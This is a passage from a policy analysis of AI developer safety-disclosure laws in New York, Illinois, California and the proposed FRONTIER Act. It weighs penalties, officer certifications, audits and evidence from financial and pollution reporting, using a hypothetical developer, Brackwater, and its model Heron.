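The bill's rule also contains a good-faith defence, which is odd because a company that knows its statement is inaccurate will rarely have made it in good faith. The defence may be meant to protect harmless simplifications. The bill bans any knowing inaccuracy, material or not, so without the defence a company that rounded 9.6% to 10% might technically break the law.

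Supporters of strict liability can argue that the developer knows its model best and that nobody should have to prove what an officer knew or intended. Strict liability might lead developers to disclose as little as the law allows, but it might also make them word their claims more precisely. Brackwater could avoid a penalty for the new discovery by writing "our six tests found no expert-level help" instead of "Heron gives no expert-level help".

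Strict liability suits false statements about facts a company can look up, such as which tests it ran and on which version of the model. Conclusions about what a model can do are better suited to a fault-based rule, because a careful developer can still get them wrong. New York's defence has a fairly similar effect, since a company will seldom have a reasonable excuse for miscounting its own tests.

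### An owner missing for 200 days

Suppose Brackwater leaves a fund with a 6% stake out of its disclosure statement and corrects the entry 200 days later. The daily fines would be:

- New York: 200 × $1,000 = $200,000
- FRONTIER Act: 200 × $10,000 = $2 million

Both rules impose strict liability, so a clerk's mistake could carry the same penalty as a deliberate omission. This is defensible because a company can usually find out who owns it, although tracing ownership through a chain of investment funds takes work.

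New York's figure could be lower. The state fines a company for each day that it "fails to correct false information". Brackwater owes $200,000 if the count starts on the day of filing, but it may owe nothing if the count starts only when the office points out the error and Brackwater fixes it that day.

The penalty could also be higher, because the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to transmit a "compliant document", and a statement that omits an owner arguably isn't compliant. The daily fine is added to other penalties under the act, so the total for a first violation could reach $1.2 million.

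The uncertain amount is larger under the FRONTIER Act. Section 4(j) sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for any violation of "this section", which also contains the registration rules. If that penalty applied to the missing owner, the maximum for 200 days would be $200 million instead of $2 million.

A court would probably limit the penalty to $2 million. The wording supports the larger figure, since a statement that leaves out a required owner violates the section, but courts usually prefer a specific rule to a general one. There would also be little reason to set a $10,000 fine if an enforcer could ask for $1 million. In addition, the bill's drafters copied most of New York's registration clause but left out the phrase that adds the daily fine to other penalties. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence.

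It is also unclear whether the penalty for a false transparency report grows each day. The bill's general penalty clearly applies, but it multiplies by the day only while a violation "continues". If the violation is making the statement, Brackwater commits it once, on release day, and owes at most $1 million. But the bill also bans conveying a false impression, and a report arguably does that every day it stays on the website.

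### When would a false statement pay?

A company that only cares about money will compare what it gains from a false statement with what it expects to pay. Let *G* be the gain, *F* the fine, and *p* the chance that an enforcer discovers the falsehood and collects the fine. If the company keeps its gain either way, its expected profit from lying is *G* − *p* × *F*. The law deters the lie only if

*p* × *F* > *G*

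Suppose a false claim about Heron's tests lets Brackwater release the model a little earlier and earn an extra $10 million, less than five days of its revenue. If the chance of a fine is 10%, the fine must exceed $10 million ÷ 0.1, or $100 million, to make the false claim unprofitable on average.

New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so Brackwater would expect to pay $100,000 and net $9.9 million. Hiring more investigators wouldn't solve this, because the company would profit even if the state caught it every time.

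Better designs tie the maximum fine to the developer's turnover or to the gain from the offense. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect information. U.S. federal criminal law lets a court fine an offender up to twice the gain from the crime.

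| Penalty | Maximum for Brackwater | Expected cost at 10% | Chance needed to deter a $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California or New York, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | Even 100% is too low |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | Even 100% is too low |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $24 million | $2.4 million | More than 42% |
| Twice the gain | $20 million | $2 million | More than 50% |
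| FRONTIER Act, false report online for 200 days, if each day counts | $200 million | $20 million | More than 5% |

New York's attorney general could try to treat every repetition of a false claim as a new violation. At $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, the total would pass $100 million at the 35th. A judge might count a handful of different false statements as separate violations, but probably not 35 repetitions of the same one.

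Even if Brackwater had to give up its profit when caught, it would still keep the $10 million nine times out of ten, so the additional fine would have to exceed $90 million to deter a false filing.

Raising the chance of detection lowers the necessary fine much faster. If an outside audit raised that chance from 10% to 60%, a fine of about $17 million would be enough. This is one of the better arguments for the audits in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version of the law, starts the audits in 2028 and requires developers to publish a redacted report. The FRONTIER Act would also allow state attorneys general to sue if they opt in, so a company couldn't rely on one busy office missing a false filing.

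The small fines do deter false filings when a company has little to gain from them. If Brackwater saved $50,000 by not checking its list of owners and had a 50% chance of paying a $200,000 fine, its expected fine would be $100,000, which is $50,000 more than it saved.

The formula leaves out the losses a scandal could cause beyond the fine. Customers may leave, engineers may resign and investors may sue. With New York's $1 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, those other losses would have to exceed $99 million, about an eighth of Brackwater's revenue, to deter the lie. Losses that large are plausible if the falsehood concerned biological weapons, but then nearly all the deterrence would come from publicity rather than the fine.

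Wrongful fines make deterrence harder. Suppose a company that lies has a 10% chance of being fined and an honest company has a 2% chance. Lying then raises the chance of a fine by only 8 percentage points, so the fine needed to deter a $10 million lie rises from $100 million to $125 million. With a fine that large, an honest developer would expect to lose $2.5 million for publishing an accurate report. Very large fines therefore need a clear rule about what counts as false, to reduce the risk of fining careful companies by mistake.

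### What company law does to the person who signs

The law firm Akerman, in a client alert, calls the Illinois law's approach loosely analogous to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. The analogy works for disclosure, but securities law also holds particular people responsible for what the company tells investors.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign two certificates.

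For each annual and quarterly report, Section 302 requires each officer to certify that they have reviewed it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and its financial statements fairly present the company's condition. The officers also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls (the procedures that bring them accurate information) and certify that they have evaluated how well those controls work. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by managers. The Securities and Exchange Commission can take civil action over a false certification.

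Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. The officers certify that a report containing financial statements complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs knowing this is untrue faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years.

The part about internal controls would be useful for AI because an officer who certifies only what they know benefits from knowing little, for example by leaving an email unread. If the officer must also certify that test results reliably reach them, it is harder to use ignorance as an excuse.

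Securities law also distinguishes between documents a company "files" and those it only "furnishes". Under section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, investors who relied on a false statement in a filed document can sue for their losses if the statement affected the price at which they traded. To avoid liability, the defendant must prove that it acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false. Section 18 does not cover furnished documents, which include many earnings announcements, but the general ban on securities fraud still does. Companies may furnish the section 906 certificate instead of filing it.

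AI laws could use the same distinction to shift the burden of proof, so that Brackwater would have to show it had believed its report. But copying the reliance requirement would be a mistake. An investor reads a company's accounts before buying shares, but the victims of a biological attack would probably never have read Heron's transparency report.

Criminal law already covers some false AI filings. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. That would cover a deliberate lie in a FRONTIER Act disclosure statement, a confidential risk summary or an IVO's report. It might not cover a lie in a report that Brackwater only posted on its website. But if Brackwater redacted any of that report, it would have to send the Under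 Secretary the full text, and a lie in it would then be a statement to a federal office.

New York has its own offence of offering a false instrument for filing, which applies when someone knowingly presents a false document to a public office. It is a felony if the person intends to defraud the state. A Brackwater employee who deliberately leaves an owner off the register could face prosecution, but one who invents test results for the transparency report probably could not under this law, because the company publishes that report and doesn't file it.

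The AI laws themselves penalize the company. The FRONTIER Act's only prison sentence is for wilfully violating, or causing someone else to violate, an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model.

Personal liability can deter a false filing when a company fine would not, because the person deciding whether to lie usually gets only a small part of the gain. If Brackwater's chief technology officer expected a $200,000 bonus for an on-time release, even a small chance of prison might outweigh it, while a company can treat a $1 million fine as a business expense. The company can usually pay an officer's legal fees, but the officer would have to serve any prison sentence personally.

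There are serious objections to holding the signing officer personally liable. A company can give the title and the signature to someone with little power to delay a release. Talented people may refuse the job, and a nervous officer may demand signed statements from dozens of subordinates, which adds paperwork but not necessarily more testing. These problems are manageable if the officer is liable only for deliberate falsehoods about facts they could check, and the company pays for careless ones.

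### New York's cybersecurity certificates

The Department of Financial Services, which runs New York's AI register, already has experience with certificates. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, applies to banks, insurers and other businesses it licenses. By 15 April each year, a company must file one of two documents about the previous calendar year:

1. A certificate that it materially complied with the regulation, based on records that can demonstrate this.
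2. An acknowledgement that it did not materially comply. This must identify the parts of the regulation it failed to meet, describe the failures and either give a timetable for fixing them or confirm that it has done so.

The company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer both sign. The company must keep the supporting records for five years, so the department can later ask what their signatures were based on.

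Amendments in 2023 gave companies the option to admit failure. Before that, a company that had missed a requirement had to either file a false certificate or break the rule by filing none. A yes-or-no certificate on AI safety would put Brackwater in the same position if it had run only five of the six required tests.

The department has penalised companies over wrong certificates. In April 2021 National Securities Corporation, a brokerage licensed to sell insurance, agreed to pay $3 million. It had certified its compliance for 2019 without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, an extra login step that the regulation required. In June 2022 the cruise company Carnival agreed to pay $5 million and gave up its New York insurance licences after the department found that its certificates for 2018 to 2020 were wrong.

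Both settlements also covered weak security, so they don't show the penalty for a false certificate alone. In both cases, the department penalised the company after hackers had broken into its systems. Discovering a false certificate after the harm has occurred is tolerable if the harm is stolen customer data, but not if it is a biological attack.

The department also has less power over AI companies. Carnival had licences to lose, while Brackwater would have only an entry in a register.

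An admission option for AI would need a discount as well, since New York also penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. Suppose Brackwater skips a test. If it admits this, it would almost certainly face a penalty of up to $1 million. If it lies and has a 10% chance of being caught, it risks $1 million for the skipped test and $3 million for the false statement, an expected cost of $400,000. Lying is cheaper unless the penalty after an admission is below $400,000. The New York Legislature tied penalties to the severity of the violation, so the attorney general and the courts could be lenient with companies that come forward, but the act doesn't guarantee leniency.

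### Can an injured person use the filing in court?

New York's act creates no private right of action. If a criminal uses Heron to attack a hospital's computers and the patients find out that Brackwater lied about its tests, they can't sue Brackwater under the act. Illinois has the same rule, and in California only the attorney general can collect the penalty.

The patients can still sue Brackwater for negligence. New York's act and the engrossed version of the Illinois law leave existing legal remedies in place, and the FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state law in place. The patients would have to show that Brackwater owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their injuries. The filings would be evidence, mostly about whether Brackwater took reasonable care.

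*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards can already influence such cases. American courts ask what practice was reasonable, which isn't always what was common. The paper cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, Brackwater couldn't defend itself simply by showing that its rivals also ran only five tests.

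Brackwater's own framework could hurt it more than an industry standard would, because promising six tests showed that the company knew about the danger and thought all six were worth running. The patients would still have to prove that the missing test would have made a difference. If that test concerned biological weapons and the attack was on computers, skipping it probably caused none of the harm. New York's act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else is to blame, and Brackwater would certainly blame the criminal.

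The patients might also be able to get confidential filings. New York exempts the quarterly risk summaries from public-records requests, but a judge could probably still order Brackwater to give the patients its own copies, perhaps under a secrecy order.

One risk is that lawyers will advise developers to promise less and write less down. Kierans and colleagues take the opposite view, citing research in which judges, attorneys and insurers from the nuclear field confirmed that thorough records of safety governance can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. Both effects are likely, depending on the company, because records help in court if they show careful work but are very damaging if they show ignored warnings.

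The patients would find it hard to sue an IVO that had approved Heron's safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic risks that materialise. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. This protection may be necessary to attract any IVOs, since one disaster could bankrupt a small organisation. But with this immunity and no fine for false reports, the main risk for a dishonest IVO is losing its licence.

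A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would protect developers themselves from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. The protection would apply if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol before release, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims could not recover damages from a developer that met these conditions, even if its carelessness caused the harm.

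Under that bill, a developer could also qualify for immunity by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models and certifying to the attorney general that it had done so. The bill bans false statements in the certificate but sets no fine for them. A fine may be unnecessary, because a developer that lied about having an agreement would presumably lose this route to immunity. After a disaster that caused $1 billion in damage, losing immunity could cost the developer a thousand times New York's maximum fine for a first violation, if it had the money to pay.

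## Do signatures, penalties and audits make company disclosures more accurate?

Independent checks have the strongest evidence of improving accuracy. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of polluting factories. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading met the legal limit. There is much weaker evidence that a signature alone makes a company's disclosures more accurate, and in theory a small penalty may have no effect.

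Most of this evidence comes from company accounts, tax games and factories, where somebody can usually establish the right answer afterwards, but nobody can do that for many safety claims about AI.

### Claims that cost nothing

A hypothetical hospital chain wants to license an AI model. Half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and the chain can't tell which is which. It would pay $10 million a year for a careful developer's model and $4 million for a careless developer's.

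If developers lose nothing by making a false claim, careful and careless ones will both claim to be careful. The chain can't tell them apart, so it pays each the average, $7 million. The careless developer gets $3 million more than it would if the chain could tell the difference, and the careful one gets $3 million less.

Economists call such claims cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models how much cheap talk can reveal when the person who knows the facts and the person who acts on them want somewhat different things. In the model, the informed person never gives the exact truth, only a range that contains it. A developer that privately rates its model's risk at 37 out of 100 might report only that the risk is "low". The ranges can be narrower, and so more informative, when the two sides' interests are closer. According to lecture slides from MIT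 OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible if both sides want the same thing, but the messages convey no information if their interests are directly opposed.

The interests of AI developers and the public partly overlap. Neither Brackwater nor the public wants Brackwater's model, Heron, to help someone carry out a massacre, and Brackwater also has commercial reasons to protect Heron's weights from theft. Even if false claims go unpunished, then, what Brackwater says about its protection against theft deserves some trust. A claim that Heron needs no further testing deserves less, because Brackwater would like people to believe it whether or not it is true.

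### When silence gives a weak developer away

Now suppose each developer can publish a test result that anyone can confirm. It can keep the result secret but can't fake it. The careful developer publishes and gets $10 million. The careless one stays silent. The hospital chain reasons that a careful developer would have published, so it learns as much from the silence as it would from a bad result, and pays $4 million.

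*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that this reasoning works with any number of quality levels and even with a single seller. Its example is a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller states that the box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven and got a better price. Buyers assume the worst quality that fits the statement, so the seller does best by disclosing everything. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) similarly showed that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

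This argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has the information, somebody can verify the seller's claims, and the seller cannot lie. If AI met these conditions, Brackwater would publish all of Heron's test results without any law. Grossman's example of a claim that nobody can check is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, mainly because "best" is too vague. "Heron is safe" is also too vague to check, while the number of tests Brackwater ran is more like the number of apples, which somebody can count.

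Inconclusive tests also weaken the argument. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's inspection sometimes gives no clear answer, so a seller with bad results can stay silent and pass for one whose inspection was inconclusive. Suppose six careful and six careless developers are tested, and a third of each group get an inconclusive result. The four careful developers with clear results publish them, while the other two careful developers and all six careless ones stay silent. The hospital chain should now pay a silent developer $5.5 million, the average for those eight. A careless developer with a bad result therefore earns $1.5 million more than it would if every test gave a clear answer.

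Tests of AI models are often inconclusive, so outsiders should be suspicious when a result is missing but can't be sure what its absence means. A filing rule could help by requiring developers to report every test they started, including inconclusive ones. An auditor can check whether a test took place more easily than customers can guess why a developer didn't report it.

Grossman also proposed warranties for products whose quality is hard to verify but whose failures are easy to see. Buyers will treat anything less than a full warranty as a bad sign. Brackwater could promise to compensate customers if Heron leaked their data, and customers could infer something about Heron from that promise. But a warranty wouldn't work for catastrophes, because a company with $800 million in revenue can't credibly promise to pay for a $500 billion disaster, and most of the victims wouldn't be its customers.

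### How large a penalty has to be

Companies can lie in their disclosures, but lying may have drawbacks for them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this situation. The drawback might be a fine after an audit, the work of falsifying the numbers or a person's own dislike of lying.

Suppose the hospital chain example has no verifiable test, but a careless developer that claims to be careful now faces an expected penalty equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Honest developers never pay. The table shows what happens once both sides understand the rules.

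| Expected penalty for a false claim | Careless developers who lie | What the chain pays for a claim of care |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $3 million | All | $7 million |
| $4 million | Half | $8 million |
| $5 million | One in five | $9 million |
| $6 million or more | None | $10 million |

In the second row, half the careless developers lie, so two-thirds of the claims the chain hears are true, and it pays $8 million for a claim. A liar keeps $4 million after the expected penalty, the same as it would have got by admitting the truth, so no developer has a reason to switch.

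The first row matters most for the laws in force. A penalty between zero and $3 million takes money from liars, but every careless developer still lies, so the hospital chain learns nothing from the disclosures. New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation falls in this range. Careful developers gain a lot from larger penalties, since customers pay them more as the liars drop out. They have a commercial reason to support tougher enforcement, provided that it rarely penalizes them by mistake.

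Kartik's own model has a continuous range of qualities, and nearly every sender in it claims to be somewhat better than it is. Readers allow for this. If developers usually added 15 points to a safety score, readers would subtract 15 and take an honest 60 for a 45. So even a developer that dislikes exaggerating has a reason to do it.

Companies that exaggerate can't claim more than the top of the scale, so many of the best ones make the same highest claims and readers can't tell them apart. Stronger deterrents to lying shrink this group but don't eliminate it. The problem is likely to be severe for a certificate that allows only "compliant" or "not compliant", because almost every company will choose "compliant". Test scores and dates can show more of the differences between companies.

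### When executives had to swear to their accounts

On 27 June 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large American companies to certify their earnings figures by 14 August. The order let researchers study how investors reacted to the certifications.

In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found no rise, compared with the market, in the shares of companies that signed, and no fall in the shares of those that missed the deadline. Both should have happened if investors had learned something new from the signatures. They call certification a "non-event" for both groups. Haslem's explanation, quoted by Florida State University (2007), was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad".

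*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) looked at the same order but found that shares in certifying companies did better, on average, than market movements would explain. Shares in the 42 bank holding companies under the order also rose by an average of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points more than expected on the day of certification, mostly because of banks that signed before the deadline. The size of the rise varied with how hard a bank's assets were for outsiders to judge.

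It is hard to say who is right. Abnormal returns depend on the researcher's estimate of how the shares would otherwise have moved, and because companies shared a deadline, the effect of a signature can't easily be separated from that of other news that week. The bank result is consistent with signatures mattering mainly when outsiders know little. But none of these share-price studies shows whether the accounts became more accurate, since investors can ignore a signature on honest accounts or trust one on false accounts.

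A more direct test would compare what companies reported with and without a signature. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) comes closer by studying companies that certified voluntarily. They were less likely than others to use accounting choices to inflate their profits, but this may be because honest companies were more willing to sign. If so, a voluntary safety certificate could help customers identify careful developers without making any developer more careful. A compulsory certificate wouldn't help customers do this, because careless developers would sign too.

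Evidence from India suggests that company accounts may be more accurate when officers must sign them. When companies inflate profits slightly, for example from 39.6 million rupees to 40 million, too many reported profits have zero as their second digit and too few have nine. Annual profits in India showed this pattern to a statistically significant degree before the Companies Act of 2013 made officers certify annual accounts, but not afterwards. Quarterly profits, which did not have to be certified, showed no such improvement. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because the same act changed other rules, including those on how long a company could keep its auditor.

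The evidence from financial reporting applies better to some safety claims than to others. Accounting rules define profit in detail, auditors check the figure, and a company that gets it wrong may have to correct it publicly. A signed statement of how many biological-weapons tests Brackwater ran is fairly similar to a profit figure. But there is no agreed definition of adequate safeguards, so an officer who signs a statement that Brackwater's are adequate has less reason to fear that anyone will prove it false. Evidence from investors' reactions is also of little use for a privately held developer like Brackwater, which has no daily share price.

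But outsiders know much less about an unreleased AI model than investors knew about large listed companies in 2002. If investors ignored the certificates because they already had the information, a truthful certificate about Heron could be more useful than one about earnings, though something would still have to ensure that it was truthful.

### Signature boxes and oaths

A signature might also appeal to the signer's conscience. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) claimed that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in. Its evidence came from two laboratory experiments with 161 students in total and data on 13,488 insurance customers who reported their cars' mileage. Governments around the world tried to use the idea, which was attractive because moving a signature box costs almost nothing.

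Later studies failed to replicate the finding that people report more honestly when they sign before reporting rather than after. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 participants, run by a group that included all five original authors. People rolled dice or solved puzzles, reported their own results and in most cases earned more for higher ones. Signing first made no difference. The sixth study repeated the first of the original experiments with 1,235 people instead of 101. Reported performance differed by 0.04 standard deviations between those who signed first and those who signed last, compared with 1.05 in the original.

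Kristal and colleagues also pointed out that the average odometer readings of the two groups in the insurance data differed by more than 15,000 miles before anyone signed the new form. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large difference in groups of that size. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, according to a note by Mazar on Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where researchers give information about their joint papers.

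That dispute was about where to sign. Kristal and colleagues said they made no claim about whether signing is better than not signing. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing that question in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, a study of 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants played an online game in which they could gain money by evading tax. Some played without an oath, and the others first took one of 21 honesty oaths that 44 expert researchers had proposed and selected.

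Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance by a statistically significant 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the others had no clear effect. Zickfeld and colleagues report that experts predicted the results better than laypeople did, but both groups failed to identify the most effective oaths. Quoted in the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, the researchers describe oaths as "low-key, cost-effective interventions" and accept that audits or punishment might work in specific contexts.

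An effect of that size justifies adding a sentence to a form, but it would probably be smaller for an AI developer, so the oath should supplement other checks, not replace them. Each player in the game knew the right answer, acted alone and had little money at stake. Brackwater's chief technology officer, by contrast, relies on what colleagues report, and lawyers may have drafted the statement. An oath also can't correct an honest mistake, so an officer who wrongly believes that Heron is safe could sincerely swear that it is. Legislators should test a certificate's wording on people before putting it into law, because even experts are poor at guessing which words work.

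### Who pays the auditor

Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains. Before the experiment, the factories chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

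Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

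Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, while the engineers found that 59% did. For 73% of the factories, auditors reported readings just under the limit, where a false reading attracts little attention. Only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new one. This suggests that the incentives, rather than the auditors' character, explain the drop in false reports.

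Under the old system, auditors with a reputation for leniency got more work, even though the regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The FRONTIER Act's ban on fees that depend on the findings would not solve this problem, because a developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

Factories under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and seems to have come from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues think this pattern arose because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten factories at least once in the year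 before the study. New York's AI office has no comparable power over a model, so more accurate reports might change developers' behaviour less.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every factory in the new system got it at the same time. A legislature that copied only the random assignment, or only the repeat visits, couldn't count on the same result.

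The repeat visits would work well for some claims about AI. A second laboratory could run Brackwater's automated tests on a saved copy of Heron and compare the scores. This might be easier than checking a factory, because a factory's pollution changes from day to day and a saved model doesn't. Trials with human volunteers would be slower and more expensive to repeat, and their results would vary more.

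Whether Heron's safeguards are adequate is a judgement, which nobody could recheck in the same way. Two honest auditors might disagree, and a bonus for agreeing would encourage them to give the conventional answer. The AI industry is also small, so an auditor who can't win Brackwater's business by being lenient may still hope for a job there.

Paying auditors from a central fund would be fairly simple. New York already plans to divide the costs of its AI law among large developers, and a state that requires audits could collect the auditors' fees in the same way.

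Repeat checks also deter more lying when fines are larger. Suppose officials rechecked 20% of claims and caught every lie among them. In the hospital example, no careless developer would stop lying until the fine exceeded $15 million, and not all of them would stop until it reached $30 million.

### When penalties make companies say less

Large fines can silence honest companies if courts make mistakes. Suppose the fine in the hospital example is $70 million and a developer that lies has a 10% chance of paying it. The expected penalty is $7 million, so no careless developer lies. But if a careful developer has a 5% chance of being fined by mistake, its expected penalty is $3.5 million, and it may stay silent to avoid that risk.

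If no developer publishes, the hospital chain pays each of them $7 million. A careful developer that published would be paid $10 million but keep only $6.5 million after subtracting the expected cost of a mistaken fine, so it doesn't publish either. The law has prevented all false disclosures, but the chain still can't tell which developers are careful. If the chance of a mistaken fine were 2%, the careful developer would keep $8.6 million and would publish.

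Careful developers are also more likely to keep publishing if they already do so. Others will then assume a silent company is careless, and it will receive only $4 million, so careful developers continue to publish even with the 5% error rate. This is an argument for making disclosure routine before raising the fines.

A company that fears lawsuits can still be vague when the law requires it to report. A statement like "Heron performed in line with our expectations" is almost impossible to prove false. Readers also have less reason to assume that a vague company is hiding something, because it may just be trying to avoid a lawsuit.

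Since 1995, American securities law has protected companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, as long as "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them. This makes it safer to publish a forecast, but it also gives lawyers a reason to attach long lists of warnings. A good-faith defence for AI developers also makes forecasts safer to publish, without requiring the warnings, though cautious lawyers may add them anyway.

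The Gujarat experiment offers some evidence that tougher checks don't have to reduce disclosure. In the first year, 70% of factories facing the new audits filed reports, compared with 74% of the others. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. But filing was compulsory and the reports had a standard format, so a factory that filed couldn't give general reassurances in place of a pollution reading.

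AI developers have more freedom. New York's act mostly prescribes topics rather than figures, so Brackwater's lawyers could probably satisfy it with a summary of Heron's test results that contains no numbers.

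## How reliable have AI developers' safety disclosures been?

Researchers have much better evidence on how much AI developers disclose than on whether their disclosures are true. Outsiders can seldom repeat a developer's safety tests the way engineers in the Gujarat experiment could visit a factory and repeat the auditor's reading. Researchers have therefore mostly measured what companies leave out.

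A disclosure can fail in three ways, and each takes different evidence to detect.

| Failure | How Brackwater might commit it | What an outsider needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | It releases Heron without a transparency report | A thorough search, and proof that the law covers Heron |
| Published late | It learns of an incident and reports it a month later | The date on which the company learned of it |
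| Published but wrong | It claims six tests and ran five | Internal records, a witness or a repeat of the tests |

### What developers leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 items about their main models, including training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use the model. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

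IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and three others were in the middle, averaging 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

The scoring was fairly careful. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest the results, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

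The fall since 2024 is harder to interpret. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged and made several others stricter, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. Companies that submit their own reports also tend to score higher, and only seven did so, down from 14. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and left them out in 2025.

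Most companies reported many safety tests but gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model can do well on questions because it has already seen them. If Heron had been trained on the prompts Brackwater uses to test whether the model refuses dangerous requests, a good score would be weak evidence of how it handles new ones.

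Companies were also especially secretive about computing power, which the American laws use to define a frontier model. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for information about the data, computing and other resources used to build their models. Outsiders may therefore be unable to confirm that a model exceeds the legal threshold.

Researchers can wrongly conclude that a company hasn't disclosed something. For six companies that didn't submit reports, the researchers and an AI agent both searched public sources. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 items per company, and the researchers found information the agent had missed on eight. If experts overlook that much, an official checking websites will sometimes accuse a company of hiding information that is on its website.

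The index awards points for disclosure without checking whether the information is true. If Brackwater described six tests in enough detail, it would earn the same points whether it had run all six or only five.

It also can't show whether the new laws work, because the researchers assessed models from before California's SB 53 took effect. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. That doesn't show the code made them more open, since companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

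*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while giving government the power to verify it. The report also discusses the choice of how detailed the frameworks should be. The index suggests this choice matters, because officials can't verify a test that the company has barely described.

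### What happened when New York City required audits of hiring software

An older law shows how hard it can be to prove that a company should have published something. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their websites and notify applicants.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices, so about 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

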